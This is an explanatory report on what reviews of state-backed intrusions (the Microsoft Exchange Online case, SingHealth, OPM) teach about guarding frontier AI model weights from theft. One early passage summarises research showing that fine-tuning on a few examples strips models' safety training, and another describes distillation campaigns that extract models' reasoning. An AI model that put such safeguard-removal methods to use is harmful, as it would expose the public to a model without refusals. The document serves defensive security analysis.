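# What independent reviews of cyber intrusions teach about protecting frontier AI model weights from state theft

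## Model weights, state hackers and incident review boards

The weights of an AI model are numbers set during training and stored in files, and anyone with a copy of the files can run the model and alter it. AI companies and governments expect state actors, meaning hacking groups that a government runs or employs, to try to steal the weights of the most advanced models. The boards that investigate major cyber intrusions have not yet had a case of weight theft, but they have investigated break-ins by state actors at other technology companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers the best known of these, in which a Chinese hacking group obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret that proves a login is genuine, and used it to read the email of senior US officials. Such reviews are among the fullest public accounts of how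 a rich and technically able company loses a closely guarded secret to a foreign government.

### What a thief gets

Training is the expensive part of making a model. A developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to secure weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs is what makes weights worth stealing. A thief who copies the file gets the benefit of the computing power, data and research that went into it without paying for them.

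According to RAND, a thief who has the weights still needs the model's architecture and the hardware to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. Many employees know it, it takes up little space, and an expert might work it out from the weights. As for hardware, Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, recommends sixty-four or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running its Kimi K3 model. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) uses this example to argue that having a model's weights is necessary but not sufficient for using it. The hardware requirement would stop most amateurs, but probably not a government.

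A thief could also quickly remove the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues managed a similar attack with about a hundred examples. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. Llama 2's weights were public, so these researchers had the same access to the weights that a thief would have.

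*The Open-Weight Paradox* draws a different lesson from the same research. It argues that fine-tuning is the weak point, whoever holds the weights, because researchers also broke the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. This is a fair point about restricting published models, but it applies less to theft, because a company can look for abuse of its fine-tuning service and close the account, but it cannot recall a stolen file.

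Why would a state want one? The obvious reason is to catch up without paying for the training. A second is privacy. State-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*, and when they do so through a company's service, the company may notice. A private copy has no such observer. People in the field take the threat seriously: when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. (Several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies, which they disclose. The deterrence item is not one of the recommendations they list as good for business.)

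RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had leaked irretrievably. Its examples are a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Guarding a copy of the weights is pointless once the developer has published them, so the concern is how much effort companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep their frontier models closed, must put into protecting theirs. RAND grades defences on five levels, and only the highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

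### Theft is not distillation

Much of the public argument about China and American AI concerns distillation rather than the theft of weights. In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to another company's model, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. The original model's weights stay with the company that owns them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the result as a different model that has picked up some of the original's abilities.

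In September 2026 the US signals intelligence agency (NSA), civilian cyber defence agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The companies allegedly got around the American companies' geographic restrictions by sharing bulk-bought premium subscriptions among teams of developers and by using grey-market resellers called "transfer stations". They allegedly also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is richer training material than answers alone. The agencies wrote that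 Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, which is puzzling because they also date R1 to early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5. They may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also judged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered them.

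The defences against distillation and weight theft hardly overlap. Against distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for unusual accounts and volumes of use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. These measures apply to people who use the model as customers. Some distillers may not need to be customers, because they can buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singled out this route as the hardest to close. The recommended measures would do little against an intruder copying files inside the company's network, or an employee helping one. Review boards have examined intrusions of this kind, so their findings bear on weight theft but offer little on distillation.

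### What an incident review board does

An incident review board investigates a serious incident to find its causes and recommend changes. It does not assign legal liability. Several other kinds of inquiry may follow the same incident, and the case for a board depends on what they don't cover.

Police and prosecutors want to identify and convict someone. They often learn exactly what an intruder did inside a victim's systems, but Knake, Shostack and Wheeler (2021) observed in *Learning from Cyber Incidents* that this knowledge may stay secret for years and then appear in an indictment, which prosecutors write to win a case rather than to teach other defenders. Many damaging incidents also involve no crime, such as when a company leaves a database exposed by mistake.

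Investigating an incident can be awkward for a regulator because its own rules may be part of what went wrong. Knake and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of more than 70 experts, heard of a few deep investigations that regulators had driven. However, several participants who had spent years inside heavily regulated organisations could not recall any reported incident that had led to one.

A compliance audit checks, usually on a schedule, whether an organisation meets a written standard, while an incident review board investigates a failure and can conclude that the standard itself was at fault. After the Microsoft intrusion, for example, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that the government update its programme for authorising cloud services for federal use and create special reviews of authorised services after high-impact incidents.

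Knake and colleagues found that companies have poor incentives to investigate their own breaches thoroughly. Victims hire firms to get the intruder out and keep the cost down. They often do so through lawyers so that legal privilege covers the work, and the prospect of a lawsuit makes everyone reluctant to investigate too deeply. One workshop participant, who had been an expert witness in litigation over a well-known breach, said that a peer-reviewed paper on its root cause was wrong because the real facts had never become public. One participant did defend company post-mortems on the ground that the people who made and fixed a mistake often understand it best, which is surely true in some companies.

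### The aviation model

The usual template for a review board is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* explains that the investigators had to be independent because the department runs and regulates much of the transport system, and an accident may expose faults in that system. Today the NTSB has about 400 staff and five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms.

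Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board may enter an accident site, seize wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge, and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. Unless a crime is suspected, the board's investigation takes priority over any other federal agency's. Investigators may also make the airline or manufacturer a "party" that supplies technical staff, though not lawyers or insurers, and can expel a party that withholds information.

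In return, those under investigation get some protection. The rules describe the proceedings as fact-finding "with no adverse parties" and say their purpose is not to determine blame or liability. The U.S. Code also bars the use of the board's reports in civil suits for damages. An airline therefore has less to lose by being candid, although the underlying facts can still reach court by other means.

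An NTSB investigation normally takes 12 to 24 months, according to the board's *The Investigative Process*. It ends with a probable cause and often with recommendations, which the staff then track and promote. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to give a formal written answer within 90 days to any recommendation the board addresses to the Secretary. The NTSB reports that it has issued more than 15,500 recommendations since 1967 and that recipients carried out 82 percent of those it has closed. About 2,800 remain open, so recipients have carried out roughly two thirds of all its recommendations, a high rate for a body that must rely largely on persuasion.

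This record is why people wanted a similar board for computer security. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, drew the comparison in 1991, and Knake and colleagues list many later proposals for a "Cyber NTSB". Little came of them until December 2020, when investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered US government networks through software from SolarWinds.

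Knake and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in the analogy with plane crashes. Unlike a crash, an intrusion may leave nothing that an outsider can see, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. Copying a file is even harder to notice because the original stays in place. Most software companies also face neither the heavy regulation nor the threat of lost lives that airlines do. Another problem is that hackers read reports too. The NTSB rarely has to worry about this because it hands the lead to the FBI or the police when a disaster turns out to be deliberate, whereas a cyber board would normally be investigating deliberate acts. Workshop participants did not think this ruled out a board, but they expected that it would need subpoena power to get companies to cooperate fully. They also wanted companies to report near misses, which are incidents in which at least one defence held.

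### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) under the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could convene it after a significant cyber incident (Federal Register, 2021, section 5). Its members were to come from the Departments of Defense and Justice, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, and private security and software companies. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists fifteen people, including a Google vice president for security engineering and a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike. The order made the SolarWinds campaign the board's first subject, but its first completed report covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software. The second report covered Lapsus$, a loose group of extortionists, and the third covered the Microsoft intrusion. The board had no subpoena power, and the Department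 of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

The third report is the one people now cite in discussions of AI companies, because the board went well beyond the technical causes. It judged that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft needed to overhaul its security culture, meaning the habits and priorities by which a company weighs security against other goals. That is blunter than the aviation model would suggest, and a judgement about culture is harder to prove than one about a missing control. How far the report can guide the protection of model weights depends on what the board and its counterparts found, whether Microsoft and others changed anything afterwards, and how much an AI company has in common with the organisations they examined.

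## The review of the 2023 Microsoft intrusion

On 11 August 2023, a month after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion, Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas announced that the Cyber Safety Review Board would review it. The board would also examine how cloud providers (companies that run computing and storage for others over the internet) verify the people who log in to their services. This wider task gave the board a reason to question Microsoft's rivals, whose answers became an important part of the case against Microsoft.

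Twelve board members took part and heard from 20 organisations. These included the US State and Commerce Departments, whose email the hackers had read, the FBI, the NSA, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, security companies such as Mandiant and Wiz, and Microsoft's cloud rivals Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Oracle. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, giving briefings and written answers from November 2023. The board's chair and deputy chair wrote that they believed it had answered every question as well as it could.

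Outsiders can check only some of the board's evidence. Many of its footnotes cite public blog posts and news reports, but many others contain only the word "Anonymized" or an organisation's name followed by "Board Meeting".

Another possible weakness was a conflict of interest, since the board's full roster included a Google vice president. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene raised this at a June 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that it was probably a mistake to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review. According to Miller's *TRANSCRIPT* (2024), Representative Seth Magaziner replied for the record that Microsoft's competitors had stayed out of the findings, the final report and the recommendations. The board's list of the twelve participating members supports this in Google's case.

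### How the hackers got in

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a piece of data that the user's browser presents to each application in place of a password. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and the application checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for every account it covers without knowing the passwords.

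Microsoft named the hackers Storm-0558 but now calls them Antique Typhoon, according to an updated note on its *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023). The board wrote that the group had been active since about 2000. Google linked at least one entity associated with the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secrets behind RSA's SecurID login codes. The Aurora hackers looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept their keys. Cloud providers therefore had more than a decade's warning that such hackers sought these targets.

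Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, apparently through Affirmed Networks, a networking company that Microsoft had bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes that the hackers had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device connected to its network. The hackers captured one of the engineer's tokens and replayed it to pass as the engineer. They had access between April and August 2021, and Microsoft judged from the documents they opened that they wanted information about how its cloud platform managed services and identities.

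In 2016, Microsoft created the signing key that the intruders later used. The key was for consumer accounts, and Microsoft meant to retire it in March 2021. Providers normally replace such keys regularly, which is called key rotation. Microsoft had automated rotation in its separate system for businesses and governments, and it planned to do the same for consumer accounts but had not finished. Staff rotated consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating them altogether. It had no alert to warn the responsible team about aging active keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

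A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, not those of businesses or governments. But customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, so in September 2018 Microsoft began to publish a single list of the details that applications need to check both kinds of key, according to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). It also gave developers code libraries that checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The developers of the mail system started using the list in 2022 and assumed that the libraries made both checks. As a result, the mail system accepted requests for business and government email from anyone with a token signed by a consumer key.

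The missed retirement date looks worse because the flaw that made the key so powerful came later. If Microsoft had retired the key in March 2021 as planned, the key would have been useless by the time the mail system acquired that flaw.

### Detection and damage

Microsoft traced the first malicious access to 15 May 2023, and nobody noticed the intrusion for a month. The board heard that it may have begun earlier, since the logs normally went back only 30 days.

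On 15 June, security staff at the State Department saw unusual activity in their mail system, and the next day a custom alert called "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert relied on a log that tracked access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft provided this log only to customers with a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had bought one. Few organisations that had the log studied it in detail, because it contained so much data. The department's staff had spent three years dealing with odd mailbox access and had built their own rules to look for it. "Big Yellow Taxi" had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on Friday 16 June.

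Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices. Its early advice led the British investigators to spend two days collecting victims' devices, which was a dead end. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that the hackers were using tokens that had a valid Microsoft signature but had never been issued by its identity system. (The board dates the revocation of the signing key to 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the discrepancy.) After Microsoft revoked the key, the hackers almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested that they had lost their access. Revocation also helped the investigation because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the key, so any further attempt to sign with it had to come from the hackers.

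By then Storm-0558 had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It had broken into the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The State Department soon realised that the hackers had targeted people preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing.

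The hackers could have used the key and the flaw together to open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. Microsoft believes they limited their targets to reduce the risk of detection.

Many victims could not find out what they had lost. The Commerce Department had not bought the premium licence, so Microsoft had not kept a detailed log for it and could only start one from then on. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers took data on 21 June, but later records dated their first access to 6 June. Some people ignored Microsoft's warnings because the messages looked like spam. Congressman Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password might be a fraud, and learned from the FBI a month later that someone had been in his account.

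### The explanation that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key. They ranged from an insider stealing the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. Nine months later the company was still working through them, and the board finished its review without finding out how the hackers got the key.

Microsoft had meanwhile given the public a more definite account. In a blog post on 6 September 2023, it wrote that its technical investigation had concluded. According to the post, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a "crash dump", a snapshot of the process at the moment it failed. The post said that a software bug had let the signing key into the snapshot, and that staff had moved the snapshot to a debugging system on the corporate network, which the engineer's compromised account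 could access. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs that could show the theft, but it called this the most probable way the key was stolen.

Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump with the key in it. It told the board so in November 2023 but left the post unchanged. It had earlier told the board that the errors were "not material". When the board asked in writing about its plans for a correction, Microsoft answered that describing them would disclose privileged legal advice. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, more than six months after publication and just as the board was finishing its review.

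In the correction, Microsoft wrote that its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure environment through "operational errors" and that the hackers had found it through the engineer's account. *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises* (Uren, 2024) downgrades this theory from "most probable" to "theoretically possible" because there was no crash dump. That seems right, because the main evidence that the key was stolen in the 2021 intrusion is that Microsoft knows of no other time when this group was in its network.

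The board objected that customers had relied on the post. Because Microsoft did not know how it had lost the key, it could not know whether it had fixed the weakness, yet its customers believed for half a year that it had.

### From technical faults to a verdict on culture

The board gave seven grounds for its conclusion that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed, including the halt to key rotation.
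2. It failed to detect the loss of its most sensitive secrets and had to hear about it from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft did not.
4. It failed to spot a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company before letting it connect to the corporate network.
5. It left its inaccurate account of the theft uncorrected for months.
6. In January 2024 it disclosed a separate intrusion, in which hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into sensitive corporate email and, as it later added, source code and internal systems.
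7. Governments, the economy and public safety depend so heavily on its products that it has to meet the highest standards.

"Individually, any one of the failings described above might be understandable," the board wrote, but it thought that together they showed a failure of controls, governance and culture. The board also concluded that Microsoft had drifted away from its own earlier standard. In 2002 Bill Gates, the company's co-founder and its chairman at the time, had told all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features.

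The best evidence for a claim about culture is a decision in which people weighed security against something else, and the clearest example is the halt to key rotation. After the outage, Microsoft stopped rotating keys and did not make automating the process a priority, which protected the reliability of the service but accepted a growing security risk. Microsoft also chose for months not to correct its blog post, while the board was asking about it, although that decision is better evidence of the company's candour than of how it ran its systems.

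Some of the other grounds are weaker. Microsoft's importance is a reason to expect more of it, but not evidence of how it behaved. The Russian intrusion suggests that the problems went beyond one old key, but it fell outside the review, and the board cited only public accounts of it.

At the hearing, Smith disputed the significance of the State Department finding the intrusion first. "That's the way it should work", he said in Miller's transcript, because no single organisation can see everything. He has a point about networks in general, but the board's criticism seems fair in this case. The State Department could see strange behaviour in its own mailboxes, but only Microsoft could have noticed that its identity system had never issued the tokens.

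### What would have stopped it

The board set out what would have happened if Microsoft had acted differently. If Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, or finished automating the process, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. The board said the same of an alert for ageing keys, although an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. If Microsoft had avoided or caught the validation flaw, the hackers could not have read any email at the State or Commerce Departments. If Microsoft had checked tokens for signs that its own software had not produced them, it would probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself.

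All of these measures concern the use of the stolen key. None would have prevented the theft, about which the board knew too little to say much. (This matters for model weights, because their owner cannot revoke them after a theft.)

The board then compared Microsoft with three rivals, which it said had redesigned their identity systems with attacks like Operation Aurora in mind. Google had moved as far as possible to tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so that it can recognise forged ones. It had also automated key rotation where it could, and shortened the life of tokens it does not record. AWS gives each user or role its own keys but signs only with narrower keys derived from them, and each signature authorises one specific action. Oracle requires every customer organisation to have its own pair of keys and sign each request with them. Hackers would therefore have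 found it much harder at AWS or Oracle to use one stolen key to reach every customer's email.

From these and other providers' practices the board compiled eight mechanisms, and it judged that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the Microsoft intrusion:

- recording tokens at issue and checking them against the record
- rotating keys automatically and often, for example monthly
- giving customers separate keys
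- binding a token to one request or session, so that a thief cannot reuse it
- using the same code to check tokens in every service
- keeping keys in isolated systems, such as dedicated hardware
- linking all the tokens that come from one login, so that defenders can follow them through the logs
- adding secret data to tokens, so that a forgery without it stands out

The board acknowledged that some of these measures have limits. Checking tokens against a record does not work when another company's application relies on the provider's login system, and dedicated hardware for keys may not be practical at the largest scale.

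### Does the verdict hold up?

The most obvious gap is that nobody knows how the hackers got the key. This weakens the criticism of Microsoft over the acquired company's laptop. Microsoft did fail to spot the compromise, but that failure had nothing to do with the 2023 intrusion if the hackers got the key some other way. Microsoft found no evidence of a malicious insider and considers one unlikely, but it has no direct evidence for the 2021 route either. Rob Joyce, who represented the NSA on the board, overstated the case in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) when he called decisions that gave security a low priority a root cause of the intrusion. Those decisions were certainly one reason the theft did so much damage, but nobody knows whether they also led to it.

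The finding that the intrusion was preventable largely holds even without an explanation of how the hackers obtained the key, because they could not have used it in 2023 if Microsoft had retired it on schedule. Microsoft is also partly responsible for the missing explanation, since it had not kept the logs that might have provided one.

A second worry is hindsight. Anyone who knows that hackers used a seven-year-old key will find its age alarming, and may forget how many other problems the engineers had to deal with. This is a reasonable defence of the developers who misunderstood what a code library did, since nobody had reported the flaw. It may also excuse missing the compromised laptop, because a skilled intruder on one engineer's machine is hard to find. The defence is weaker for the key, because Microsoft had itself chosen a retirement date and had already automated rotation for its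 business customers. Pausing manual rotation just after an outage linked to it was defensible, but it is harder to defend leaving it paused for two years without even an alert, when hackers had been going after login secrets since at least 2009.

The board's best reply to the charge of hindsight is that each of the eight mechanisms was already in use at one or more major cloud providers. They were therefore feasible, and other companies had seen the need for them before this intrusion. But any single provider may not have used all eight, so the board may have held Microsoft to a combined standard that none of its rivals would have met.

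The board also relied largely on Microsoft's rivals for information about their own defences. Its footnotes for Google, AWS and Oracle cite its meetings with each company, and it describes no independent test of what they said. Smith told the House committee that he did not believe the board had shared the companies' statements with Microsoft, though he added that he could be wrong. If he was right, Microsoft had little chance to dispute the comparison before publication.

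The verdict on culture is the hardest part to establish from one case. Microsoft had about 226,000 employees in 2024, according to Smith. The board studied the company because of the intrusion and did not examine a wider sample of decisions, including ones in which Microsoft had put security first. It wrote that Microsoft had given too little priority to investment in security, but gave no figures for what Microsoft or its rivals spent. It also did not investigate any rival's failures in similar depth. The report makes a strong case that security came second in the consumer identity system, one of the most sensitive parts of the company, but a weaker case about Microsoft as a whole.

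Some evidence from outside the review supports the board's verdict. On the morning of the hearing, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had dismissed an employee's warnings about a serious login flaw for fear of losing government business, and that Russian hackers later exploited the flaw in the SolarWinds campaign. Magaziner quoted a former employee in the article as saying that people were promoted for releasing a "new shiny thing", not for fixing security bugs. If accurate, this is better evidence about culture than an old key, because it concerns what the company rewarded. Smith said that he had not yet read the article and that the flaw was in a standard used across the industry.

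### Microsoft's response

When the report came out in April 2024, Microsoft thanked the board and accepted part of its criticism. In a statement to TechTarget, the company said recent events had shown the need for "a new culture of engineering security in our own networks". It also stressed that it faced well-resourced state hackers who operated "without meaningful deterrence".

Microsoft had conceded more by June 2024. In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, his written testimony to the House committee, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility "without equivocation or hesitation" for every issue the board had raised. He agreed that stronger steps would have prevented both the Chinese and the Russian intrusions, and wrote that the company had decided to embrace the criticism of its culture.

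Smith was less accommodating under questioning. Representative Rob Menendez asked him whether Microsoft had drifted from Gates's 2002 instruction, as the board had found, and Smith said no. He thought the company had hired so many security specialists that other employees came to rely on them and stopped seeing security as their own job. This is also a cultural explanation, and a fairly plausible one, but it is less critical of management than the board's. Smith also said that the passage about the uncorrected blog post had surprised him more than anything else in the report. His staff had told him that the change of theory gave customers nothing to act on, but he conceded that they should have updated the post anyway. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described him as accepting responsibility at times while also deflecting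 criticism.

Microsoft's acceptance adds less to the board's case than it might seem, because a company that supplies an estimated 85 percent of the federal government's productivity software has good reason to sound contrite before Congress, whether or not it agrees. Its specific admission that stronger steps would have prevented the intrusions is better evidence, because it goes against Microsoft's interest and matches the board's own analysis.

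Observers also disagreed about how seriously Microsoft had taken the intrusion before the board reported. Uren wrote that once the company had shut the hackers out, it returned to normal operations and did not re-examine the security of its cloud as a whole. Smith pointed to the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme launched in November 2023, building on work begun that summer. The board knew about the programme and wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee it closely.

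### The recommendations

The board made 25 recommendations. By Smith's count, sixteen applied to Microsoft, four of them to it specifically and twelve to all cloud providers.

| No. | Addressed to | What the board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft's chief executive and directors | Publish a plan for security reform with specific timelines, and hold leaders at all levels to it |
| 2 | Microsoft's leadership | Consider giving new features lower priority until security has improved substantially |
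| 3 | Microsoft and all cloud providers | Take responsibility for customers' security and make it a business priority |
| 4 | Microsoft and all cloud providers | Stop charging extra for security logs |
| 5 | Cloud providers | Log all access to signing keys and identity systems, and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires |
| 6 | Cloud providers | Design identity systems to prevent total compromise, using mechanisms such as the eight above |
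| 7 | CISA | Check every year which practices the major providers follow, and publish the results |
| 8, 25 | US standards agency (NIST) and partners | Update federal security controls to reflect attacks on cloud identity systems |
| 9 | Large enterprises | Check companies that they acquire for existing compromises |
| 10 | Cloud providers, with CISA | Agree a minimum standard for free logs, kept for at least six months |
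| 11–13 | Cloud providers and standards bodies | Adopt newer identity standards, and strengthen them against state hackers |
| 14 | US cloud providers | Report suspected state intrusions to the government, even where no rule requires it |
| 15–16 | Cloud providers | Be open about what they do and do not know after an incident, and correct errors promptly |
| 17 | Cloud providers | Disclose all vulnerabilities, including those that customers need not fix |
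| 18–20 | Cloud providers and the US government | Create an unmistakable alert for victims, confirm that they receive it, and put them in touch with official help |
| 21–24 | The federal programme for authorising cloud services (FedRAMP) | Re-examine older authorisations, appoint technical advisers, review services after major incidents, and require free logs |

Most of these recommendations respond directly to something that went wrong. The advice on logs comes from the Commerce Department's inability to review past activity, the advice on corrections comes from the blog post, and the proposed alert comes from the experience of victims like Congressman Bacon.

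The board's recommendations on culture are mild after such a harsh verdict. It wrote that Microsoft's customers "would benefit" if its chief executive and directors focused on security culture, and that its leaders "should consider" putting off new features. It did not define an adequate culture or say how anyone could tell that Microsoft had achieved one. The technical recommendations are much easier to check, and the board proposed that CISA do so by examining the major providers every year and publishing its findings, including any company's refusal to answer.

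## Other official reviews and the causes that recur

The Microsoft review covers one company and one intrusion, so it cannot show whether Microsoft's failings were unusual. Other official inquiries have examined the theft of patient records in Singapore, the theft of personnel files from the US government, and a break-in at a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites. Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, the investigators in all three cases could compel evidence.

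### SingHealth: warnings that stopped short of management

In 2018 hackers copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients of SingHealth, one of Singapore's public healthcare groups. They also took the outpatient medicine records of about 159,000 of these patients and repeatedly looked up those of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong.

Four days after announcing the theft, Singapore's government convened a Committee of Inquiry with legal power to summon witnesses. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019), a retired judge chaired the committee, and the other members were the chairman of a cybersecurity company, a healthcare executive and a trade union official. The committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days. It closed the hearings only when national security or patient confidentiality was at stake, so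 outsiders could follow much more of its evidence than of the Microsoft review's.

The published report leaves out the network's design, the technical flaws the hackers exploited, and who they were. In the *Government's response to the report of the COI* (2019), the minister responsible told parliament that the government knew the attacker's identity but would not comment further. The committee attributed the theft to an "advanced persistent threat", a term for skilled groups that run long campaigns and usually have links to a state.

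SingHealth owned the patient database, but a separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran it and handled its security. barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces much of the committee's executive summary, which describes the attack. The hackers infected office workstations around 23 August 2017, probably through phishing, and then did little for several months. From December they moved through the network until they controlled the servers that connected staff to the database. In May 2018 they began trying to get into the database from those servers.

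On 11 June, IHiS's administrators saw unauthorised logins to the servers and failed attempts to enter the database, and they saw similar activity on three more days that month. The hackers obtained working database credentials on 26 June and started copying records the next day. An administrator spotted the strange queries on 4 July and worked with colleagues to stop them. IHiS's senior managers learned of the activity only on 9 July, four weeks after the first signs.

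The committee found that the manager in charge of responding to security incidents held back from reporting because he expected more pressure on himself and his team once management knew. The evidence also suggested that staff feared looking bad if it proved to be a false alarm. SingHealth's information security officer did not understand what he had heard and left the decision to that manager. Both men misunderstood what counted as a security incident, and the administrators had no framework for reporting one.

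This is better evidence about security culture than most of what the Cyber Safety Review Board had on Microsoft, because it explains why particular people made a particular decision. The decision mattered because a prompt report on 11 June would have given IHiS sixteen days before the hackers took the first records. Even that might not have been enough, because the hackers got back into the network after IHiS had found them. SingHealth responded by cutting its staff's computers off from the internet.

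The committee also blamed technology and management. In early 2017, testers authorized by IHiS had found weak administrator passwords and poor separation between sensitive systems, but IHiS mismanaged the repairs and left some of the flaws in place. It kept an unneeded network connection open between the servers and the database. It had set up two-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) for administrators, but left other ways in that did not require it. SingHealth was ultimately responsible for the database, but it depended wholly on IHiS, and SingHealth's managers had no view of the security risks.

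The committee concluded that the theft "was not inevitable", a more cautious verdict than the one on Microsoft. It accepted that a group this skilled may be hard to keep out of a network, but argued that IHiS could have stopped the attackers before they reached the data. One of its sixteen recommendations was to require staff to report any attempt to compromise a system, including a failed one. Under that rule, staff would have had to report the events of 11 June.

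### The Office of Personnel Management: one intruder watched, another missed

In 2014 and 2015, hackers stole background investigation files on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handles human resources for the federal government. Many of those people had applied for security clearances. The hackers also took 4.2 million personnel records and 5.6 million people's fingerprints. Security companies linked the hackers to China.

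Krebs on Security (2016) summarised congressional investigators' timeline of the OPM breach. On 20 March 2014, a government response team told OPM that someone was taking data out of its network. OPM decided to watch this intruder, whom the investigators called Hacker X1, to learn what the hacker wanted. On 7 May, a second intruder, Hacker X2, logged in with credentials from KeyPoint, a background-check contractor, and installed a backdoor. On 27 May, when X1 was getting close to the background files, OPM carried out a plan known as the "Big Bang" to expel X1, and believed that it had solved the problem. X2 took the background files that July and August, and OPM found the first sign of X2 only on 15 April 2015.

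*The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes an inquiry by Republican staff on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, which can issue subpoenas. The committee's requests to OPM achieved little at first. OPM sent more than 175 pages of visitor logs with almost everything blacked out, and even hid the names of its press officers. The committee issued a subpoena in February 2016, seven months after its first request, and then got key documents with few redactions. Contractors had already voluntarily handed over some of the same emails in August 2015.

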